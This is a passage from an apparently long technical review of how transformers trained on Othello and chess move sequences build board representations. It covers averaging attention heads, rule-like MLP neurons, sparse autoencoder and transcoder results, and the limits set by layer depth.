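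The attention patterns may also vary more than "almost constant" suggests. Over 200 games, the variance of the attention weights averaged 0.0007 per head, or a typical deviation of about √0.0007 ≈ 0.026. That is small compared with the changes in a head whose weights swing between 0 and 1, but it is more than a third of the 0.067 that each move would get if a head spread its weight evenly over 15 moves. These heads could still be adjusting their averages to the game in ways that matter for some squares.

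Step 1 explains why the network needs several layers of averaging. A head in layer 3 can read the earlier positions only as they stood after layer 2. According to a comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a network that finishes computing its board in a late layer can't use those finished boards to compute the next one. Consistent with this, probes of Othello-GPT show that the board in each layer is very accurate up to some point in the game and then becomes less accurate.

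The last MLP layer can also get nearly everything it needs through attention. When the author replaced its input with only the output of the last attention layer and the stream after the first layer, the top prediction was illegal 0.061% of the time, against 0.007% normally. Some of the information that comes through attention may be from the current position, though, because a head can give weight to its own position as well as to earlier ones.

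### Heads that search for one move

In some Othello heads, the attention weights do depend on content. Wong found one in the 6×6 network, which has eight layers and about 6 million parameters. Head L2H5 (with layers numbered from zero) puts most of its weight on the position where a player moved to D5, and writes "D5 is not empty". If nobody has played there yet, it attends to the first position in the game instead and writes "D5 is empty". The single direction for whether D5 is empty accounted for over half the variance in the head's output.

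Heads need this fallback because softmax weights must add up to one. When no earlier move matches, a head must still put its weight somewhere, and the first position is a harmless place for it.

L2H5's contribution is less clear. Probes could already detect which squares were empty after a single attention layer, and Wong couldn't say why a later head would compute this again for one square. Empty squares are easy to identify in Othello because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. In the larger Othello-GPT, according to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the embedding marks the square just played, and some heads in the first layer pass this mark to later positions. A flat average is enough to identify occupied squares, since any weight above zero on moves to B3 means that B3 is occupied.

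### Attention patterns in chess networks

Chess models have been harder to reverse-engineer. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposed an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer computes the board from games in PGN.

A year earlier, Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, had classified the attention patterns of the chess network that Toshniwal and colleagues trained. It reads one square at a time and has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They ran it on the first 20 tokens of 1,000 human games, which is five moves by each player, and averaged each head's attention weights over the games. Four patterns came up repeatedly:

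| Pattern | Where the head puts its weight | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Big Checkers | All earlier moves by one player | 20 |
| Columns | Only starting squares, or only landing squares | 7 |
| Window Pane | In the typical case, White's past landing squares when White is about to choose one, and roughly everything otherwise | 7 |
| Checkers | Earlier tokens of one kind, alternating with the kind of token being predicted | 3 |

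The most common pattern, Big Checkers, is the chess version of the "mine" and "theirs" heads. Depending on its offset, a Big Checkers head attends to the moves of either the player to move or the opponent. Of the 37 heads in the table, 32 are in the first seven layers. By layer 9, the logit lens already gives scores close to the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 92%, so the patterned heads are mostly in the layers that largely determine the output.

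Of the remaining 107 of the 144 heads, some combine several patterns and others have patterns that appear only once or twice. One head in layer 3 attends to the previous starting square when the network is choosing a landing square, and to both players' earlier landing squares when it is choosing a starting square. Two heads in layer 1 attend exactly four tokens back, to the same player's previous move. Three heads in the last layer spread their weight widely, which Davis and Sukthankar take as a sign that these heads' weights depend on the position.

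These attention weights are averaged over games, so they are weaker evidence for averaging heads than the variance measured in Othello-GPT. If a head always attended to the latest move on a given square, that move would come at a different point in each game, and an average over 1,000 games would look like a smooth spread over many moves. Openings also resemble one another, so a head could look constant in the first ten moves and vary much more later. To tell whether a head takes a fixed average or searches for a particular move, researchers would need to measure how much each weight varies between games, separately for openings and later positions. Attention patterns also show only which moves a head reads from, not what information it copies from them.

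Alternating attention alone doesn't show that a network is reconstructing a board. *RePAIR* (2026) describes a chess model that attends across whole board positions in a game, some of them hidden. Its attention maps also show alternating bands, and the paper suggests that heads may follow one player. Because this model receives complete positions, the bands must do something other than help it work out the board from a list of moves.

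### Cutting off the early game

If the network builds its board by adding up moves from the whole game, limiting how far back its heads can attend should make it less accurate. To test this, Toshniwal and colleagues (2022) trained one network with full attention and another whose heads could attend only to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves. Both networks again had to predict a legal landing square from the starting square, in games already 51 to 100 moves long (counting each player's move separately).

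| Training games | Full attention | 50-token window | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% | 73.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 93.4% |

The window reduced performance by 1.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that can't revisit its input at all, did even worse.

The window applies to each layer separately, which helps explain why the loss from it is small even though most of each test game lay outside it. A head at token 200 can read token 151, which may already hold information from token 102, and so on. Five layers are enough to reach the start of a 100-move game, and the network has twelve. A windowed network can use the early moves only after other positions have relayed them, and each relay takes up a layer. With more training games, the network seems to learn to relay them fairly well.

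The LSTM results don't generalize to all recurrent networks. The newer recurrent designs that Walker and Lyons tested beat the transformer at small sizes. With two layers, the transformer got 74.4% of states in human games completely right, while the recurrent networks got between 96.6% and 99.1%. With one layer, the transformer got 26.7% and the recurrent networks got between 41.2% and 52.0%. A network can therefore track a chess game without looking back at all the earlier moves. A recurrent network doesn't need to keep each move once it has updated its stored state, whereas a transformer has to collect the moves again at every position, and a shallow one can do little further processing on them.

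### Counting arrivals and departures

The following example is constructed, to show what an averaging head could contribute in chess and where it would fall short. For any square and either side, the side occupies the square if

start + arrivals − departures − captures suffered there = 1

Here "start" is 1 if the side has a piece on the square at the beginning of the game. The total is always 0 or 1. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6, a few squares work out as follows:

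| Square and side | Start | Arrivals | Departures | Captures suffered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6, Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c6, White | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b5, White | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b8, Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is a sum over moves, which attention heads compute well. The Columns heads that Davis and Sukthankar found would be suited to it, since a head that attends only to landing squares could add up arrivals and one that attends only to starting squares could add up departures. Their data don't show that the heads do this.

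The trouble is that a head computes an average, because its weights have to add up to one. Suppose one head averages over Black's moves and another over White's. Black has made three moves and one of them landed on c6, so the first head reports 1/3. White has made four and one of them captured on c6, so the second reports 1/4. The difference is

1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

when the right answer is 0. After Black's next move both sides have made four moves and the error disappears, as long as that move doesn't touch c6. It comes back as soon as White moves again.

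Later layers could fix this in two ways. They could multiply each average by the number of moves it covers, which the network can work out from the position in the list. Or they could apply a threshold. If Black has made n moves and White n + 1, a piece that arrived once and is still there gives 1/n, and a piece that arrived and was captured gives

1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1))

The false signal is only 1/(n + 1) as large as the true one, so a cut-off halfway between them separates the two easily. The cut-off has to change with the move number, because a real piece gives a signal of 1/3 at move 3 but only 1/40 at move 40. Applying the cut-off and adjusting it both take a nonlinear step, so they belong in an MLP layer.

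A single head that covered both players' moves would avoid the mismatch. Black's arrival and White's capture would each get a weight of 1/7, so they would cancel exactly. But the head's values would have to include who made each move, because the token "c6" is the same for both players.

Another solution is to weight recent moves more heavily, as the Othello heads do. A side's arrivals on a square and its losses of that square also alternate, since a piece can't arrive on a square its own side already holds. If arrivals count as positive, losses count as negative, and the weights grow steadily, the sign of the sum shows which happened last. With weights of 1/28, 2/28 and so on up to 7/28 for the seven moves of the example, Black's knight arrives on c6 with weight 4/28 and is captured with weight 7/28. The sum is −3/28, so Black no longer holds c6. If Black recaptures with 4…dxc6, the eight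 weights run from 1/36 to 8/36 and the sum becomes (4 − 7 + 8)/36 = 5/36, so Black holds the square again. Only squares that no move has touched give zero, and for those the network needs information about the starting position.

Even then, the signals get weaker as the game gets longer. The random games in the benchmark by Walker and Lyons average 328 moves, against 69 for the human games. Their six-layer transformer got 99.96% of states right in the human games and 72.9% in the random ones. This drop fits the averaging account but isn't good evidence for it, because the recurrent networks, which don't average over the game in this way, also lost accuracy. One six-layer design fell to 61.2%, and the best model in the study reached only about 80%. Part of the drop may come from the move counter, which the networks had to output and which reached values rarely or never seen in training.

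### What the notation leaves out

The counting rule assumes that the network can see every arrival, departure and capture. Neither PGN nor UCI gives it all three.

| What the network needs | PGN | UCI |
|---|---|---|
| Landing square | Given | Given |
| Starting square | Usually left out | Given |
| Kind of piece | Given by its letter, or by no letter for a pawn | Left out |
| Capture | Marked with "x" | Left out |
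| Check | Marked with "+" | Left out |
| The rook's move in castling | Implied by "O-O" or "O-O-O" | Left out |
| The square a pawn disappears from in an en passant capture | Left out | Left out |

With UCI, counting is straightforward but identifying the piece is harder. The seventh move of the example is b5c6. To identify the piece now on c6, a reader has to trace it back to b5, then use the earlier move f1b5 to trace it to f1, and recall that White's bishop starts there. Identifying a piece that has moved ten times takes ten such steps. An average can't follow this chain, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The network needs heads that search by content, or some simpler clue, such as the fact that only a bishop or a queen could have moved from f1 to b5.

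PGN has the opposite problem, in that "Bxc6" names the piece but doesn't mention b5, the square the bishop left. The network can copy "bishop" from the most recent move to c6, but the count for b5 stays at 1 until the network identifies which bishop moved. This is easy here because White's other bishop moves only on dark squares and c6 is light. It is harder in cases like the earlier "Ne2", where only the positions of other pieces determine which knight moved.

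Chess-GPT reads PGN one character at a time, which adds a difficulty. The openings 1.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 contain the same characters, so a flat average over characters can't tell them apart. The network has to join "N", "c" and "6" into one move before it can usefully average over moves. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes find very little of the board after the first layer of such a network. Probes already reach about 91% accuracy after the first layer of the Othello network, which reads a whole move at a time. The board isn't clearly defined partway through a chess move, for example at the "f" in "Nf3", so the 2024 paper probes it only at the full stops that follow the move numbers.

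The marks for check and capture give a network information it would otherwise have to compute. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf tested the eight-layer Chess-GPT on positions in which the player to move was in check. Removing the "+" signs reduced the share of legal moves from 99.3% to 57.6%. Removing the "x" from captures reduced it less, from 99.1% to 89.6%.

Those drops probably overstate how much the network depends on the marks, since it had never been trained on games without them. Further training on 10,000 games without "+" raised the share of legal moves in unmarked checks to 92.2%. The network might have learned a new way to detect check, or learned to use board information it already had. Similar training without "x" instead lowered the share of legal moves to between 45% and 49%. Yusuf suggests that the "x" may be more basic to how the network processes a move, or that something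 was wrong with the training setup.

### Castling and en passant

Karvonen (2024) reports in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chess-GPT learns to castle and capture en passant. Both moves are exceptions to the counting rule, because they change a square that doesn't appear in the move's notation.

Suppose White castles on move 4 of the example instead of capturing. In UCI this is e1g1, the king's move. The rook also goes from h1 to f1, but no token records that. The count for h1 stays at 1, although the square is now empty. The count for f1 stays at 0, since the bishop has left, although the rook now stands there. The network has to correct both counts itself, but only if the piece on e1 is the king, so it needs information about which piece is there. In another game, e1g1 could be an ordinary rook or queen move.

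En passant is harder to track. After 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5, White can play exd6, which removes the black pawn from d5 although White's pawn lands on d6. If the network always subtracts the captured piece from the landing square, Black's count for d6 becomes 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, and the pawn on d5 stays on the board. The "x" in PGN doesn't distinguish en passant from other captures, so the network has to detect that d6 was empty.

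The rights to make these moves are also part of the game state, and tracking them requires opposite kinds of memory. White permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved. If the king goes from e1 to e2 and back, the count for e1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as if it had never moved. The model therefore needs to track whether any piece has ever left e1, and whether the rook has left its corner or been captured there. A flat average over the whole game retains this information, provided later layers can distinguish 1/n from zero, whereas the signal would gradually fade in an average that favours recent moves.

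En passant is available only if the latest move advanced a pawn two squares, placing it beside an enemy pawn. A uniform average over a long game would give that move very little weight, so a head that attends only to the latest move is better suited.

Walker and Lyons suggest testing castling and en passant separately to find further weaknesses. The chess attention patterns above are not enough to determine how a network handles these moves, because they come from each side's first five moves, when many players haven't castled yet and en passant captures are rare.

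## How MLP layers turn gathered moves into a board

After attention has gathered the earlier moves, the board at the current position is still out of date. It lacks the newest disc, and any discs that the latest move trapped still have their old colour. Updating them depends on conditions, such as "flip D3 only if C2 already belongs to the same player". The neurons of the MLP layer apply such conditions. Neuron k has the activation

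aₖ = g(wₖ · x + bₖ)

Here x is the rescaled stream, wₖ and bₖ are learned, and g is a smooth version of ReLU. If three facts each add 1 to the sum and bₖ is −2.5, the neuron becomes active only when all three are true.

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it updates the same squares every time it fires. A neuron that flips D3 in one game can't flip F6 instead in another. A network that updates its board this way needs many neurons, each tied to particular squares.

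### Marking squares as occupied

For each of the 60 playable squares, Othello-GPT's first MLP layer seems to have one neuron that fires only when a player has just moved there. For B3, it is L0N1442 (neuron 1442 in layer 0, the first layer). *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* matched neurons to squares in one game and checked the matches by hand in about 20 others. Each neuron's push towards "not blank" was more than 100 times the average for the layer.

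At later positions these neurons don't fire, because the latest move is elsewhere, so attention has to supply the information. Head L0H2 brings it from one move back and L0H3 from two moves back. Other heads in the layer spread their weight over all of one player's earlier moves, which would cover moves further back, but the author didn't check this.

It isn't clear why the network needs these neurons, since each move's embedding could point directly along the "not blank" direction. One suggested explanation is that the network stores the fact twice because it has spare capacity.

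### A neuron that updates part of a column

Working out who owns a disc is harder. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one square, C4, just after a player moves to A4 early in a game. A probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability after layer 0, then correctly classifies C4 as "theirs" after layer 1. The player who has just moved is now the opponent, so every disc the move flipped should become "theirs".

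The MLP layer produced most of the change, with the largest contribution from neuron L1N421. Its behaviour fits a simple rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't have to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty.

L1N421 supplied about 37% of the shift on C4, and the signal that a player had just moved to A4 supplied about 60% of the neuron's activation. Multiplying the two gives

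0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22

so this path explains between 20% and 25% of the change, for one square at one move of one game. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30%. They also push several squares in the same column towards "theirs", so even this small update is the work of several overlapping neurons.

The condition on B4 works by inhibition. Neuron L0N377 fires when a player moves to A4 while B4 is empty, and its output keeps L1N421 from firing. If B4 appears among the earlier moves, heads L0H1, L0H4 and L0H5 pass on a strong negative signal that stops L0N377 from firing. These heads have fairly constant attention weights, so they are averaging heads, and the neurons turn the sum of their outputs into a yes-or-no condition. The analysis doesn't cover how the network tests whether C4 is occupied.

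The rule is sometimes wrong, because a move to A4 can trap discs along the edge or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. The author looked at 50 games:

| Squares B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Fires correctly |
| At least one empty | 6 | Stays silent |
| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Fires wrongly |

The neuron was therefore correct in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired, or 84%. In the other seven, the probe's reading of the affected squares settled later, but was correct by layer 4.

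A rule that is wrong this often may still be the best available so early in the network. Applying the exact rule of Othello in layer 1 would require information about who owned B4 and C4 before the move. That depends on earlier flips, and the boards that attention can read at that depth are still unfinished. Information about which squares are occupied is already available, so the network can use it to make a rough estimate that is corrected later.

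### How far local rules explain the network

In 2024 four researchers proposed that Othello-GPT computes the whole board from many independent rules like this one, each confined to a small part of the board. L1N421's rule, for example, doesn't apply when the same pattern appears elsewhere on the board. They also saw the network's record of individual squares change back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as it would if the network were combining many unreliable rules. They couldn't rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

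Their most complete evidence concerns a later step, in which the network uses the board to find legal moves. The line that makes a move legal, from the empty square to the player's own disc at the far end, is between 3 and 8 squares long. Counting both directions, the number of possible lines is

rows and columns: 32 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 672

diagonals: 4 × (36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 364

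or 1,036 in total. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of lines making one particular move legal. Each had an F1 score above 0.99, where F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the lines at this standard, and 90.6% with the threshold lowered to 0.9.

Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Removing one from layer 7, the last layer, raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this suppression evens out the predictions, because the network trained on random games in which every legal move was equally likely.

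Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as "is E2 theirs?". The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

They then replaced the activations of these well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, across whole layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations. The trees therefore capture most of the information that the rest of the network uses from those neurons.

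A more specific test used two different lines that could make the same move legal. The researchers removed the neurons whose trees matched one line, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4:

| Effect on the legal move | Targeted line | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
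| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The removed neurons matter more for their own line. But in almost two-thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising the line. Singh and colleagues also conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms.

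Rule-like neurons are most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses its board representation to work out legal moves. The evidence is weaker for layers 0 to 4, which build that representation. These layers seem to build only one linear record of the board. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a probe used after layer 5, a new probe they trained was only 33% accurate, which is chance for three possible labels.

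### Keeping only the flipping neurons

Research on the previous colour circuit, in which heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, also tested whether dedicated neurons flip discs in Othello-GPT. The idea came from neurons such as L1N1411, which changed D3 back to "yours" and marked it as flipped at move 19 of the example game. Its weights suggest that it responds when a disc lands on F5, G6 or H7 and traps a diagonal line ending at C2. These are the only playable squares from which a player can trap D3 against C2, so one neuron covers all of those captures.

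Each flipping rule specified the disc at the far end of the line, the direction of the flip, and the number of trapped discs, from one to six. A neuron counted as following a rule if its activation over 10,000 games averaged more than 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the experiment kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied and set all the others to their average activations. A probe's readings of which discs were flipped in the altered network were then compared with those from the normal run.

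Keeping only the matched neurons worked no better than averaging out every neuron in the layer, except in the later layers, where a large number of neurons matched the rules and so stayed in place. The author had expected the test to succeed and called the result mild evidence against the local-rules account. A bug could also explain the result, since the author had thoroughly checked the setup on only one example.

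The result counts against a simple version of the account, in which a few neurons can carry out each capture alone. It is weaker evidence against a version in which many overlapping rules correct one another, because the network would then also need neurons that cancel mistakes, and the test removed any that didn't match a flipping rule.

The method for classifying neurons could also have caused the failure. A neuron can pass the 0.17 threshold by responding to something that often accompanies a capture, and a neuron that becomes less active during a capture can never pass. The comparison also included squares that the layer normally changes from "flipped" to "not flipped". The rules only described how discs become flipped, so a network could follow all of them and still fail on those squares.

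Replacing neurons with trees gave a better result than the flipping test partly because Singh and colleagues left the poorly explained neurons in place, whereas the flipping test averaged out everything without a matching rule. Together, the results suggest that rules describe many neurons well, but that those neurons can't build the board alone. A useful next test would start from the flipping neurons and add back the others in groups to find out which ones restore the correct flips.

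### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons may also be the wrong units to look for. A network can represent more facts than it has neurons by giving each fact a direction that partly overlaps with others, an arrangement known as superposition. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated facts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

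Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its strength. Training rewards an accurate copy of x but penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero. A transcoder has the same structure but takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. Researchers can therefore use an autoencoder trained on the residual stream to study what the network has stored there, and a transcoder to study what the layer computes.

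Karvonen and co-workers tested sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello networks in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used two scores. Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as a white knight on f3, and finds the F1 score of the single feature that detects it best. Reconstruction uses every feature that is at least 95% reliable as a sign of some fact, and measures how much of the board the active features reveal together. These are the best results for the residual stream after the sixth layer:

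| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is high although coverage is only about half, so most facts have no feature of their own. A feature might instead respond to a common arrangement of pieces and so indicate the state of several squares at once. Probes score higher on both measures, but unlike the autoencoders, they are trained on labelled boards.

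These scores depend heavily on the autoencoder. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report that found features for only 9 of 180 facts about the Othello board. In 2026 they compared eight autoencoder designs on one layer of Othello-GPT, all with a similar number of active features, and the reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. If an autoencoder fails to find a fact, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't store it.

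A feature's label can also be misleading. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained autoencoders on every layer of an Othello network. In the second to fourth layers they found features that seemed to detect stable discs, which the opponent can never flip. But a disc in a corner is stable as soon as a player places it, so a feature that only detects whether the corner is occupied would also score well as a detector of stable discs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their features may detect simpler edge and corner patterns instead, and that the results varied with the random seed.

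### Rules extracted from a smaller Othello network

The most detailed results so far come from a smaller game, 6×6 Othello. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) used a six-layer network with a 128-dimensional residual stream. Its most likely moves were legal 99.62% of the time. Replacing any one MLP layer with a transcoder kept that figure above 99.2%, so if some features remain unexplained, it is unlikely to be because the transcoder copied the layer badly.

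Zhang fitted a decision tree to each feature, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the board and the earlier moves. The table gives the share of features that a tree predicted with an F1 score above 0.99 or above 0.90.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
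| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple local facts and later layers hold more complex ones. But the steady decline depends on the strict threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 3 and then rises. Many late features are still roughly predictable, but only with deep decision trees that are hard to read as rules.

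This seems to conflict with the finding that rule-like neurons in Othello-GPT are most common in layers 5 and 6. This may be partly because Singh and colleagues left out their network's last layer, which simple rules explained badly, while layer 5 is the last layer of Zhang's network. Zhang's F1 scores also depend only on predicting whether a feature is on or off, whereas Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's exact activation, with shallower trees and fewer facts. Because of these differences, Zhang's higher scores don't show that features are easier to explain than neurons.

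Zhang also replaced the feature for "the latest move was to square 32" with the one for square 18 at one move, and the network responded as if a player had moved to 18. The probability of moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and that of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

In another test, Zhang turned off nine layer-4 features related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, either because other features held the same information or because later layers restored it. All of these tests used a single game, so they show that the features can affect predictions but not how often they do.

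For chess, there is less evidence about how MLP layers build the board than about which concepts appear once it is built. Some of the autoencoder features that Karvonen and co-workers found respond to a pattern anywhere on the board, such as a rook attacking a queen. Researchers have also applied these tools to networks that receive the board as input, including Leela, where Lin and colleagues use sparse replacements for the layers. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained autoencoders on the MLP outputs of Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, and scored the features against 93 labelled chess concepts. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3 and found many that respond to forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved. Because these networks receive the board, we can learn little from their features about how Chess-GPT builds its own.

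### What a larger network might do with more neurons

A network with more neurons could use them to add rules of the same kind. For example, it might have a version of L1N421's rule that also requires B4 to belong to the right player. It could replace several local rules with a broader one. Or it could keep the same rules and divide each among more neurons. These possibilities predict different results:

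| What changes with size | Number of distinct rules | Neurons per rule | Effect of removing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rules | Rises | Stays about the same | Similar, but in fewer positions |
| Broader rules | Falls | Stays about the same | Similar, but in more positions |
| Same rules, more neurons | Stays the same | Rises | Smaller |

In a move-sequence model, a single neuron can't apply a broader rule that detects a capture anywhere on the board and flips the right discs, because the neuron always writes to the same squares. It can cover several captures that flip the same disc, as L1N1411 seems to do. A later layer could combine many local detectors into one that activates when there is a capture anywhere on the board, but its output wouldn't identify which discs to flip.

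Squares do share some structure in how Othello-GPT stores its board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe that combines one vector for each square with one for each label ("mine", "theirs" or "empty"). It reaches 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters that separate linear probes need. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board. But the paper explicitly doesn't claim that the network computes with these vectors, so this isn't evidence of broader rules.

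In a board-input model with one token per square, the same neurons run on every square, so a single rule can apply to the whole board. Comparing Othello-GPT with Leela would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of this design. A better comparison would be between several Othello networks trained on the same games, with the same number of layers and stream width but different numbers of neurons in each MLP layer.

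For each of the 1,036 lines, researchers could find the smallest group of neurons whose removal stops the network from recognising that line. The group's size would show how widely the network spreads the rule for that line, and the number of other lines the removal affects would show how broad the rule is. The same test would work for flips, using a probe to read which discs change. If no small group is enough to stop recognition of some lines, the network may not be using separate rules for them.

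Counting features would not show whether a network had gained rules, because a larger dictionary could raise the count even if the network had not changed. Karvonen and co-workers found that autoencoders with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096 on the same network. In Zhang's transcoder, one feature in layer 2 had 29 duplicates.

Nobody appears to have made this comparison. The researchers who proposed the local-rules account suggested training Othello networks of different sizes to see how their features change, and the tool that Singh and colleagues released for finding the neurons behind a given rule could help. Zhang's network is smaller than Othello-GPT, but it also plays on a smaller board and has a different attention design, so differences between the two can't be attributed to size.

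## How extra layers could change the method

Extra layers let a network perform more steps in sequence, whereas extra neurons let it apply more rules in a single step. Some ways of tracking a board only work with enough sequential steps, so an 8-layer and a 16-layer network could store the same board but compute it differently.

### A finished board comes too late

At earlier positions, an attention head can read only the output of the layer just below its own. Suppose a network finishes computing the board for move 20 in layer 6. At move 21, heads in layers 1 to 6 can't read that board. Heads in layer 7 can, but by then the network should already have computed the board for move 21. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) points out that this limit applies even when a network generates one token at a time and every layer has already processed the previous token.

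A transformer that updated the board one move per layer could track only eight moves with eight layers, and 16 with 16. Ordinary transformers have this limit, and one reached 68% accuracy on one state-tracking task in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020). A version whose early layers could read the output of later layers reached 100%.

Researchers are still designing ways to remove the limit. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), for example, the network passes a summary of its output back to its first layer at the next token. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), running each token through the same layers several times doesn't remove the limit, because the state still moves upwards with each update. Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT have no feedback of this kind, so they need a method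 that doesn't depend on finished boards.

A network could process several moves per layer, for example handling a 64-move game in eight layers of eight moves each. But *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) notes that the width required grows exponentially with the number of moves per layer, unless the network exploits some structure in the problem. With 1,968 possible chess moves, there are 1,968⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ sequences of eight, counting illegal ones, which is too many for any network to memorise.

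### Averaging, correcting and pairing

The structure of some problems lets a model solve them in a fixed number of averaging steps. If each token either flips a light switch or leaves it alone, an attention head can add up the flips and the MLP layer can check whether the total is odd. One layer is enough for any sequence length the model has learned to count to. The earlier example of counting arrivals and departures on a chess square works in much the same way. Extra layers would help little with these problems, because the first few layers already compute the answer.

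A network can also use approximate rules to build a rough board and correct it layer by layer, as Othello-GPT seems to do. This avoids the timing problem because the rough board is available early. Each extra layer allows another round of corrections, and the board doesn't have to be complete by any particular layer.

The third option is to combine moves in pairs. After stage k, position t holds the combined effect of the latest 2ᵏ moves, which the network gets by joining two shorter runs:

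E(t, k) = E(t − 2ᵏ⁻¹, k − 1) followed by E(t, k − 1)

The number of moves covered doubles at each stage, so n moves take about log₂(n) stages: 6 for 64 moves and 7 for 128. Here is a constructed example, using moves four to seven of the game 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 in UCI:

| Moves combined | Effect on whatever stands on these squares |
|---|---|
| b8c6, f1b5 | b8 goes to c6, f1 goes to b5 |
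| a7a6, b5c6 | a7 goes to a6, b5 goes to c6 |
| All four | f1 goes to c6, a7 goes to a6, the piece from b8 is captured |

The network can combine the effects of runs of moves without working out the full board after any earlier move. It uses the fact that f1 holds a bishop only when it applies the combined effect to the starting position. Because moves are combined in pairs, the length of the run determines the number of stages, and the network doesn't need a separate step for each move that a piece has made.

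Pairing moves suits chess in UCI better than it suits chess in PGN or Othello. Even in UCI, the effect of e1g1 depends on whether the move is castling. In PGN, the network has to work out the missing starting squares before it can combine moves. In Othello, the discs that a move flips depend on the colours of other discs, so the effect of two moves isn't a fixed list of squares.

### What the theory guarantees

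Liu and colleagues study machines with a finite number of states, where each input changes the state by a fixed rule:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Chess can be treated as a machine whose state q is the game state and whose input σ is the move. A transformer can provably simulate any such machine on T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T, by combining inputs in pairs. Many machines, called solvable, need only a fixed number of layers, however large T is. They can be built from counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. For the rest, any fixed number of layers fails once the input is long enough.

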